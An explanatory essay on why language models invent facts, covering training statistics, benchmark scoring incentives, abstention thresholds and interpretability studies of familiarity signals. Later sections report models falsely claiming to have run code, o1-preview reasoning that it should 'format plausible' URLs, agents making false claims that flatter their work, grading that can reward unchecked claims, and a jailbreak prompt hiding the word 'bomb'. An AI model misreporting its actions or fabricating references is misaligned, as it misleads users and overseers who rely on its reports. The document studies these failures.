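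A single run can't show whether a task was passed reliably or by luck. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 tasks passed at least once over five runs, but only 12 passed every time. Each model's average score barely changed between the original and repeated runs, because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. Retrying doesn't help with errors that recur on every attempt. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) found one type of task that nearly every agent failed repeatedly.

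It is unclear how much newer models improve on this. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task, and found that consistency was low across the models and had improved little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. *CausalDS* (2026) ran 45 data-analysis tasks ten times each and found that one recent model, GPT-6 Astra, was fairly consistent on tasks with a right-or-wrong outcome. Its chance of succeeding every time was close to its chance of succeeding at least once, while for GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B the two were already far apart after five runs. GPT-6 Astra was less consistent when it had to estimate a range of values, and its worst result on those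 tasks got much worse as the number of runs increased.

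## Unknown birthdays: why training produces invented facts

In May 2025, Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, but his birthday is in the fall. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation. GPT-4o gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and the year 2002. DeepSeek-R1 gave a different title, from Harvard in 2005, and Llama 4 Scout gave a third, from MIT in 2007. The real dissertation, from Carnegie Mellon in 2001, is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning". None of the models searched the web.

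Making DeepSeek-V3's output repeatable would only have made it give the same wrong date every time. Kalai and colleagues propose a two-part explanation for why it gave a date at all, which they revised for the journal Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Pretraining produces invented facts even if the training text contains no errors. Later training doesn't fully remove the invented facts because the usual way of scoring models rewards guessing.

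### Every text generator is also a classifier

The first part of the argument compares generating valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can be used for the second task, because it assigns a probability to every text, and texts with a probability above a chosen cut-off can be counted as valid. If a model's probabilities can't separate true statements from false ones, the model will also generate false ones.

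To make this exact, divide all plausible texts into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. The training text follows a distribution $p$ that contains no errors. The model's own distribution is $\hat p$, and its error rate, $\text{err}$, is the probability that a text it generates belongs to $E$. The classification test takes half its items from $p$ and half at random from $E$. The model counts a text $x$ as valid if $\hat p(x)>1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") be the share of test items it gets wrong. Then for every model,

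$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta,\qquad \delta=\big|\hat p(T)-p(T)\big|$$

The fraction $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. For each person, one birthday is correct and 364 are wrong. $T$ is the set of texts above the cut-off, and $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability the model gives those texts and the total the training distribution gives them.

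Suppose the training distribution consists of true birthday statements about 100 people, all equally common. The model has memorized 80 of the birthdays but has no data on the other 20. It gives each memorized statement a probability of 1%. For each of the other 20 people, it spreads 1% evenly over 365 dates. There are 36,400 possible errors, so the cut-off is 0.002747%, and each statement about those 20 people falls just below it, at 0.002740%. The classifier therefore rejects all of these statements, including the true ones. The true ones make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 10%. The model and the training distribution both give the memorized statements a total probability of 80%, so $\delta$ is zero. By the theorem, the error rate must be at least 20% − 0.27%, or 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9%, because the model generates a statement about one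 of the 20 people a fifth of the time and is wrong on 364 dates out of 365.

The proof deals with the two kinds of classification mistake separately. An error above the cut-off makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than $1/|E|$, over twice as much. Valid texts below the cut-off make up half as much of the test as they do of the training distribution. The total probability that the model gives to all texts below the cut-off differs from the training distribution's total by at most $\delta$. Valid texts contribute at most $|V|/|E|$ to the model's total, since each has a probability of no more than $1/|E|$, so the model must give the rest to errors.

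### Why pretraining keeps the model calibrated

The theorem implies many errors only if $\delta$ is small. Kalai and colleagues treat $\delta$ as a weak measure of miscalibration. Calibration here concerns the probabilities a model assigns to texts, not the confidence it expresses in words.

In the example, a model could avoid all errors by generating only the 80 birthdays it has memorized. It would give those statements a total probability of 100% instead of 80%, so $\delta$ would be 0.2 and the theorem would no longer require any errors. But the model would assign zero probability to the other 20 true statements. The pretraining loss is $-\log p$, which is infinite when $p$ is zero, so pretraining discourages such a model.

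A more general argument leads to the same conclusion. We can multiply the probabilities of all texts above the cut-off by a common factor, then rescale all probabilities to sum to 1. The size of $\delta$ equals how steeply the loss changes as that factor moves away from 1. If $\delta$ isn't zero, a small adjustment to the factor lowers the loss, and training will tend to make that adjustment if the model is flexible enough.

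OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 support this for base models. Before reinforcement learning (training that rewards preferred outputs), GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy. This is limited evidence, because choosing among four letters is much simpler than writing free text. After reinforcement learning, the probabilities matched its accuracy less well, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to a finished chatbot, whose post-training may have moved it far from calibration.

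### Facts without a pattern

The classifier's error rate depends on the kind of statement. Spelling follows patterns that a large model learns well, so base models rarely misspell words. Other statements follow a pattern that a particular type of model can't represent. In the 1980s and 1990s, many language models predicted each word from the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of" to predict the next word, so it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If half the sentences are about a woman and half about a man, it must be wrong at least half the time.

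Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a person's birthday is missing from the training data, the date has no influence on the model. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* therefore treats the date as if it were drawn at random after training. The model is tested on classifying dates as valid or invalid, with half of the test's weight for this person on the true date and half spread over the wrong ones. Whichever dates the model marks as valid, its average classification error is exactly one half. Apart from small corrections, the rate at which the model generates wrong dates is at least twice its classification error, so it is wrong whenever it gives a date for such a person.

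The overall error rate depends on how often questions concern people missing from the data. Kalai and colleagues estimate this from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Suppose the data mention birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are the only one for that person. A mention removed at random has a 20% chance of being about someone who doesn't appear in the other 999. Comparing a new mention from the same source with all 1,000 is nearly the same test, so about 20% of new mentions will concern someone not in the data. The idea goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing.

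The model may have memorized all 200 of those birthdays, but their number indicates how many others are missing. The paper bases its rule of thumb on this: if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should be wrong on at least 20% of birthday facts.

The full statement includes corrections. Let $\text{sr}$ be the singleton rate, $N$ the number of training examples and $|E_c|$ the number of wrong answers to question $c$. With a probability of at least 99%,

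$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and 100 million examples, the error rate is at least 18.0%, minus $\delta$. With one million examples, the guaranteed minimum falls to 7.7%, so the rule of thumb is guaranteed only for very large data sets. Kalai and colleagues also prove that this rule is close to the best possible. With 100 million examples, a calibrated model that memorizes every answer it has seen and guesses evenly on the rest would have an error rate of at most 20.1%.

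A developer could in principle forecast which topics will produce fabrications by counting the facts that appear only once in the training data, but a user without access to that data can only guess which facts are rare.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the errors. The singleton rate excludes examples that abstain, but it still counts every fact that the text gives once. If the text answers 70% of birthday questions and abstains on the rest, a calibrated model can match those rates without learning when to abstain. When asked about an unknown person, it can abstain 30% of the time and invent a date the other 70%.

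The singleton rate doesn't explain every fabrication. Country capitals appear many times in the data, so the bound is uninformative for them, and models rarely get them wrong. Books and articles also tend to appear many times, on personal pages and in other papers' bibliographies, but models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

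### Testing the theory by fine-tuning on invented lives

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship between singletons, calibration and fabrication. Miao and Kearns first trained very simple models on 10,000 film facts at a time, varying the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements the models generated rose from about 0% to about 50%. A perfectly calibrated model's false-statement rate would have had to reach nearly 100%, but the models' miscalibration also rose, which lowers the minimum rate set by the theorem.

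They then fine-tuned (further trained) four small, older pretrained language models on 10,000 made-up biographies with birth dates, colleges and employers. The models fabricated less and learned faster when more of the biographies were repeated.

Deliberately making a model miscalibrated also reduced fabrication. With 28% of facts appearing once, the researchers repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training. This cut the fabrication rate of one model, T5-Small, by roughly 40%. Repetition makes a model overconfident about some facts, so it generates those more often and unfamiliar combinations less often. The model may then bring up the repeated facts too often. Accuracy stayed about level with the repetition, but kept improving slowly without it.

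In two GPT-2 models, which have the same basic design as most current chatbots, late repetition increased fabrication, while early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%. Kalai and colleagues say the study largely confirms their theory, and two of them reviewed it for the journal that published it. The study supports the general relationship, but early repetition might not reduce fabrication in a large modern model.

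Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can itself cause fabrication. According to Kalai and colleagues, Gekhman and others found in 2024 that fine-tuning on new information can lower the hallucination rate at first and raise it later. Miao and Kearns cite 2024 work by Kang and others in which unfamiliar examples increased hallucination. One plausible explanation is that sample answers containing facts the model lacks train it to give specific details whether or not its earlier training supports them. A company that fine-tunes a model to add its own product information could therefore make the model less reliable.

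### Why a guess never loses

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know a birthday, but most benchmarks discourage this by scoring answers only as right or wrong. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Guessing has the same advantage on any question where a guess might be right. Of the ten benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, only WildBench gives any credit for abstaining, and even it may grade "I don't know" below a fair reply with factual errors.

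Kalai and colleagues show the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When both models were instructed always to guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy on the first test came from abstaining, not from having learned fewer facts.

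This shows that developers have an incentive, but not how strongly they respond to it. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored lower than o4-mini on this measure. Three of the paper's four authors are current or former OpenAI employees. Their explanation puts much of the responsibility on shared benchmarks, but each company decides what its own training rewards.

### Putting a price on errors

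The remedy they propose is to subtract points for wrong answers. Choose a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs $t/(1-t)$. If an answer has a probability $q$ of being right, its expected score is

$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is positive only if $q$, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold $t$, so a model should answer only in that case. At $t=0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, answering would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6 points, on average, so it should abstain. The table shows the same model under other thresholds.

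| Threshold | Cost of an error | Expected score if 60% sure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong scoring) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Penalties for errors are an old idea, used in several school and university entrance exams. Kalai and colleagues' main addition is to state the penalty in the question itself. The right penalty depends on the use, since an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for an elevator. When the penalty is stated, one model can guess where guessing is harmless and abstain where errors are harmful, rather than having to trade accuracy against errors under an unspecified penalty.

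### Trials of stated penalties

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models from 2025. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. This should catch many invented birthdays, because the date tends to change from one attempt to the next, but it can't catch an error that the model repeats.

| Model | Right-or-wrong score, rule unstated | Same, with safeguard | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | Same, with safeguard |
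|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard raises every model's score when the penalty is stated but lowers it under right-or-wrong scoring, so a developer who cares about the right-or-wrong score would leave it out. Stating the penalty also helped without the safeguard. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.18 when the researchers stated the penalty and 0.05 when they didn't.

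The models nearly always abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9, so answering "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

Small open models respond even less. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 scored below a program that always abstains. Adding a line that told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models were responding to the wording rather than the threshold, so a high abstention rate doesn't show that a model is following the scoring rule.

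Moon tested whether the models failed to follow the threshold because they had no usable estimate of their chance of being right. Moon showed them one of their own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. Even with this estimate, they averaged 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it.

Applying the threshold outside the model worked better in some conditions. Moon asked each model how likely its answer was to be correct, adjusted that figure using questions with known answers, and kept the answer only if the result was above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this method kept 46% of the answers, of which 71% were right, and clearly outscored the "I abstain" instruction. But when Moon calibrated the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another with more obscure facts,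 the adjustment failed under the distribution shift, and the method did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than always abstaining.

### Training models on the penalty

Developers can also use the penalty as a reward in reinforcement learning. Earlier attempts produced models that abstained equally often whatever the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced this to a common step in the training method. The model generates a group of answers to each question, and the method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

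Suppose two answers in a group of four are right and two are wrong. At a threshold of 0.5, the rewards are 1 and −1, and at 0.9 they are 1 and −9. After the division, the rewards become 1 and −1 at both thresholds, so the larger penalty has no effect. Without the division, they become 1 and −1 at 0.5, and 5 and −5 at 0.9. He and colleagues left out the division. They also gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, because very large penalties made training unstable.

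Their method produced a model that responded to the threshold. Averaged over eight benchmarks, a version with 4 billion weights abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% that the higher threshold requires.

The method did much worse on facts that have no pattern. On a version of SimpleQA, the accuracy of a larger model with 30 billion weights fell short of the threshold by 37 points on average, the same as after ordinary training. The model abstained more, which roughly halved its losses, but it still scored lower than it would have by always abstaining. According to He and colleagues, errors on such questions often come from missing knowledge, which limits how much a confidence threshold can help. But a model should abstain when it lacks the facts.

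*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a scoring rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that it can estimate its own chance of success. What a model learns from such training can also be brittle. Moon trained a model with 7 billion weights to abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0.75, it answered 1% of questions, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised this to at least 93%.

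### Is fabrication inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues write in their summary for OpenAI's website that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain". Their own theorem might seem to support the opposite view, that language models will always hallucinate. Several writers have argued for that view. Kalai and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues (2024) among them, and also credit that paper with showing that AI systems make errors on computationally hard problems.

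Their counterexample is a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers the questions in the database, does arithmetic, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else, so it never fabricates. This is consistent with the theorem because the program is badly calibrated as a model of language, with a large $\delta$. Hard problems don't force it to fabricate either. If nobody can decrypt a message in a reasonable time, "I don't know" is a valid reply.

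The counterexample refutes the claim that every possible system must fabricate, but few people would want a chatbot that answers only a fixed list of questions. Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical work from 2024 and 2025 showing that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. The practical dispute is therefore about how many useful answers a model would have to give up to avoid fabricating, and neither side's proofs settle that for real chatbots.

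A base model may not have memorized a birthday that appears in a single obituary, but a search tool can find it. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucinations but argue that it can't eliminate them. Some birthdays aren't published anywhere, and when a search finds nothing, right-or-wrong scoring still gives a made-up date a better expected score than "I don't know".

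## What happens inside a model when it invents an answer

A language model that has not memorized a person's birthday can make up a date or abstain. The statistics of training explain why made-up dates are common, but not why the same model abstains for some names and invents dates for others. To find out, researchers study the numbers the model computes between receiving a question and producing the first word of its answer.

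### A famous athlete and an invented one

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. The researchers asked it to name, in one word, the sport that Michael Jordan plays, and it answered "Basketball". When they asked the same about "Michael Batkin", an invented name, it apologized and said it could find no definitive record of him.

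The model abstains here only because of post-training. When the researchers removed the chat format and gave the model the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". In ordinary text those words nearly always come before the name of a sport, so pretraining favors naming one even if the model has no information about the person.

Lindsey and colleagues propose that, in a chat, signals favoring an apology are active by default, so the model abstains unless a familiar name suppresses them. The model fabricates an answer when a name is familiar enough to suppress these signals but the model lacks the requested fact.

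As a made-up example, suppose abstaining has a default score of 6 and the model's best guess has a score of 4. With an unfamiliar name, the model abstains. A famous name might subtract 5 from the score for abstaining, so the model answers, and it has probably memorized the right answer. A half-familiar name might subtract 3, which lowers the score for abstaining to 3. The model then gives its guess, although nothing in the calculation has checked whether the guess is right.

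The researchers found a real error that fits this account. They asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, the model did not name one.

### How researchers find the signals

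A language model processes text in layers of neurons, units that each output one number. Lindsey and colleagues thought most neurons were hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things, so they trained a substitute for the neurons, made of 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. They labeled a feature by reading passages of text in which it is active. The "can't answer" features, for example, are active where an assistant questions a user's premise or says it has too little information.

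For a given prompt, the researchers trace backwards from the first word of the answer to see which features raised or lowered which others. The trace is only a hypothesis, because the substitute does not reproduce the model exactly. To test it, they force a group of features up or down in the real model and check whether the output changes as expected.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used a simpler tool called a sparse autoencoder. At each layer, the model's state at a given token is a long list of numbers $x$. The autoencoder approximates it as a sum of a few fixed directions $d_j$:

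$$x\approx b+\sum_j a_j d_j$$

Here $b$ is a constant, and $a_j$ is the activity of feature $j$, which is zero for most features. To "steer" the model, researchers replace $x$ with $x+\alpha d_j$ for some strength $\alpha$ and continue the computation from there.

### Turning abstention into fabrication and back

When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, the model stopped declining to answer and named seemingly random sports, including chess. Suppressing the same features in the Jordan prompt sometimes led to one-word answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

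The interventions also worked on the questions about papers. Strengthening the features made the model invent a paper by Batson, and the effect grew with the strength of the intervention. Several of these features were already active in the Karpathy prompt, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

This is good evidence that the features can cause or prevent fabrication. However, the pushes had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the features probably account for only part of the effect. In one test, activating the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt failed to make the model abstain. The researchers report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they published successful cases. Their results therefore can't be used to estimate what share of the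 model's fabrications arise as the Karpathy error did.

### Familiar names in other models

Ferrando and colleagues had already found similar signals in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. One signal was active on the film title "12 Angry Men", and another on the altered title "20 Angry Men".

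Adding the unknown-name direction made the smaller Gemma model abstain on almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing that direction from its weights made the model abstain much less often. Adding the known-name direction reduced abstention only slightly. All of these effects were weaker in the two larger models.

The unknown-name direction also affects what the model can retrieve. To answer a question about a player, the model has to use attention to copy information from the position of the player's name to the end of the prompt. Adding the direction reduced the attention to the name, even for famous players.

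The researchers found these directions in base models, but the directions also control abstention in the chat versions. Post-training therefore seems to connect abstention to a recognition signal that pretraining had produced. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), a more recent study of Gemma-4-12B, supports the idea that recognition and abstention are separate steps. Pushing the model toward "unfamiliar" made it abstain on every well-known name, and pushing it the opposite way made it answer every question about unknown and invented names. A different direction, in later layers, suppressed abstention without changing familiarity.

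In some models, the internal signal that a name is unfamiliar is barely connected to whether the model abstains. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion weights. A simple statistic of their internal activity, measured before the answer began, separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 or higher. Yet in 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of whom were obscure or invented, the models abstained twice and hedged once. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports that, for little-known names, some models often abstain while others always write a confident biography.

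A model can also recognize a name and still get the facts wrong. The smallest of Brzezinka's models distinguished famous athletes from invented ones about as well as the largest did. But under strict grading, the largest model described 19 of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts, while the smallest did so for none.

The type of question also affects how often models invent answers. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) describes tests with invented subjects, such as a star called Bolo-03459. These names can't be familiar to a model, so the default of not answering should hold, but models often answered anyway, saying for instance that the star is in Scorpius. They did so more often when a single linear formula could approximately convert any subject into its answer. The researchers suggest that other types of question depend more on information about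 the particular subject, so models may be more likely to decline to answer when that information is missing.

Fame alone doesn't explain errors either. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on choices between scientists. The models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what would happen if they simply favored famous names. In one setting of a GPT model, the error rate fell from 13.5% to 8.2%. The researchers attribute the errors to associations between a person and particular attributes, such as a field or an award. The Karpathy error also fits this explanation, since the model named a paper strongly associated with his field.

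### Neurons that predict wrong answers

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked instead for signals of the wrong answer itself. They asked six models trivia questions, repeating each question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They then trained a linear classifier to distinguish the two groups by neuron activity during the answer, with a penalty that pushed it to use as few neurons as possible. The classifier needed fewer than one in 1,000 of the model's neurons.

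The table shows how often the classifier was right about new answers, compared with a classifier that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The last two columns cover questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented medicine.

| Model | Trivia, selected neurons | Trivia, random neurons | Invented things, selected neurons | Invented things, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
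| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 68.4% | 96.7% | 69.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6% | 65.2% | 95.9% | 58.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9% | 62.0% | 71.9% | 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 56.1% | 43.1% | 50.6% |

The selected neurons predicted errors well in most models when tested on invented things, but in Llama 3.1 8B they did worse than random neurons. They also predicted errors in the base versions of the models, which supports the argument by Kalai and colleagues that fabrication begins in pretraining. But the training examples did not separate invented answers from false claims the model had learned from its training text, so the neurons may signal wrong answers in general.

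Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Higher activity generally made models more likely to accept a false premise in a question (such as that cats have feathers), follow misleading text, abandon a right answer when a user disputed it, and obey harmful instructions. The researchers conclude that the neurons promote compliance with whatever the user seems to want. None of the four tests measured how often the models invent facts when answering ordinary questions.

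Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, measured error rates in three models with 3 to 8 billion weights. Silencing the selected neurons changed the rate of wrong answers by only 0.2 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The neurons can thus help detect errors without causing them.

Their detection also failed to transfer between subjects. Across five models and six subjects, a classifier had an average AUROC of 0.783 on the subject it was trained on and 0.563 on the others. In one model, a classifier trained on computer code scored 0.210 on moral questions, which means it usually rated right answers as more likely to be errors than wrong ones. This result is less damaging than it looks, because the six subjects included judging the tone of financial news and spotting security flaws in code. A wrong answer on those tasks is a misclassification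 rather than an invented fact, and there is little reason to expect the same neurons to signal both. Transfer mostly worked when Gao and colleagues tested it between sets of factual questions.

### How the first words commit the model to a story

Because each token becomes part of the input for the next, the choice between answering and abstaining depends heavily on the first one. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured this choice as a margin:

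$$\Delta=\text{top score of a token that starts an answer}-\text{top score of a token that starts an abstention}$$

A positive margin $\Delta$ means the model favors answering. In 97.6% of cases across ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights, the sign of $\Delta$ matched whether the full response gave an answer, so the choice is nearly always settled before the first word appears.

The margin is a sum of contributions from the network's parts, so the researchers could find the parts that matter most. Those that favor answering tend to act in earlier layers than those that favor abstaining, which are often too weak to reverse the margin. It stayed positive for 27% of questions that had no supported answer. This differs from the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the model abstains by default and a familiar name overrides that default. Both accounts describe a competition between answering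 and abstaining, but models with different post-training may have opposite defaults.

Strengthening the late parts up to threefold reduced unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7%. It also raised abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%, so the intervention mostly replaced one kind of error with another.

Once a model has begun an answer, the words it has already written make it less likely to abstain. Suppose a model has a 45% chance of opening with an apology and a 55% chance of opening with "One notable paper by Andrej Karpathy is". If it produces the second opening, the only natural continuation is a title, and the chance of abstaining might fall below 1%. The reader sees a fluent sentence but not how close the choice was. After the ImageNet title, the most likely next sentences describe that paper. They may correctly give its year and results, which makes the false claim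 about Karpathy more convincing. Gao and colleagues cite earlier research in which small deviations grew into fabrications in this way.

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) changed the internal state of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, to steer it toward abstaining when it was about to invent an answer. The steering reliably made the response open like an abstention, typically with the word "As", but only about a third of these responses ended as abstentions. The rest went back to giving an answer. Forcing the model to start with those words, without changing its internal state, had the same success rate. In this model, the signal seems to control how a response begins rather than what the model has memorized. Steering the other way turned most abstentions into fabrications but left correct answers intact.

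A model can also change course partway through an answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt that hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words. The model spelled out the word and began to explain how to make one, but started the next sentence with "However" and refused. The researchers linked the switch to features that mark the start of a sentence. The model refused for safety reasons and was not admitting that it lacked knowledge, but the example suggests that a sentence break gives a model a chance to abandon an answer.

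### Missing images and silent audio

In the cases so far, the model lacks a fact, but sometimes it lacks the input that the question is about. A user may attach a scanned document from which the software extracts no text, or paste a link to a page that requires a login. The model then receives the question without the document or page, and often without any error message.

OpenAI tested this by removing images from prompts but leaving the questions about them in place. Its model o3 gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. These figures come from Hetzscholdt (2026), *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an essay written by Claude that cites OpenAI's tests. OpenAI lists the reasoning version of GPT-5 as the successor to o3, so the rate fell by about nine-tenths in one generation.

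The known-name account doesn't explain these answers well, because the question need not contain a name. The model may instead be responding to a familiar type of question. People who ask what a chart shows have nearly always supplied one, so in the training data such questions are usually followed by a description. Nobody has traced the circuit behind these answers, so this is a guess.

Speech transcription provides an older example. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, as it was in 2023. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence or false associations. Whisper invented text more often for speakers whose recordings contained longer pauses, including people with aphasia, a language disorder that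 often follows a stroke.

Whisper also generates text token by token. During a pause the audio provides little information, so the words already transcribed may have more influence on what comes next. The link between pauses and invented text fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Whisper can invent a sentence without a familiar name or a question to prompt it, and a reader may have no reason to suspect the sentence because it reads like the rest of the transcript.

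### Actions that never took place

A model can also claim to have done something it has not. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, sometimes says it has run code when it has no means of running any. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found no sign of this with their ordinary test prompts. Earlier researchers had needed a large automated search to find prompts that trigger it.

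Kane and colleagues also looked for the tendency by training the model on examples of such false claims while letting only 5% of the trainable weights change. The model made false claims at 64% of the level it reached when all the trainable weights could change. For two comparison behaviors, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was 0%. The researchers take this as a sign that the tendency to make false claims was already present. The comparison is imperfect because developers probably train models specifically against the other two behaviors, which could make those behaviors harder to learn.

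One possible cause is how developers reward models. Halstead and Westover point out that the program that grades a response during training may receive only the final text, not the work behind it. A false claim to have checked something can then receive as much reward as a true one, and more than an admission that nobody checked. They argue from incentives and don't measure how strong the effect is.

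When asked for references, OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, wrote in its reasoning that it "cannot retrieve actual URLs, so should format plausible ones", according to Futurism's *Scheming AI*. Misplaced familiarity cannot explain this, since the model stated its limitation and then ignored it. Such cases may be uncommon. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports on 16 models that worked as agents for dozens to hundreds of hours each. They often produced false claims that made their work look better, but none wrote in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then did so.

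### Whether one mechanism covers every case

Some evidence suggests that models process missing information and unanswerable questions in partly the same way. Nguyen and colleagues tested models on questions with no definite answer, passages that lacked the answer, and puzzles missing a necessary document. They found the same pattern of an early push to answer and a late, weak correction. A small classifier that read the relevant parts of the network was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models themselves at deciding when to abstain. It also improved decisions on two sets of questions it had not been trained on.

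The neurons that Gao and colleagues found could extend this to missing images. More activity in those neurons made models accept false premises more often, and a question about a removed image has a false premise. But neither group tested images, audio or claims about actions. Nguyen and colleagues also left out wrong answers to answerable questions, such as the one about Karpathy.

At most, the evidence supports a common starting point for invented answers. Training makes a complete-looking answer the likely output unless a separate signal stops it. That signal can fail because a name is familiar, because unfamiliarity does not lead the model to abstain, or because training has rewarded a false account of the work. A single remedy is therefore unlikely to work for all three.

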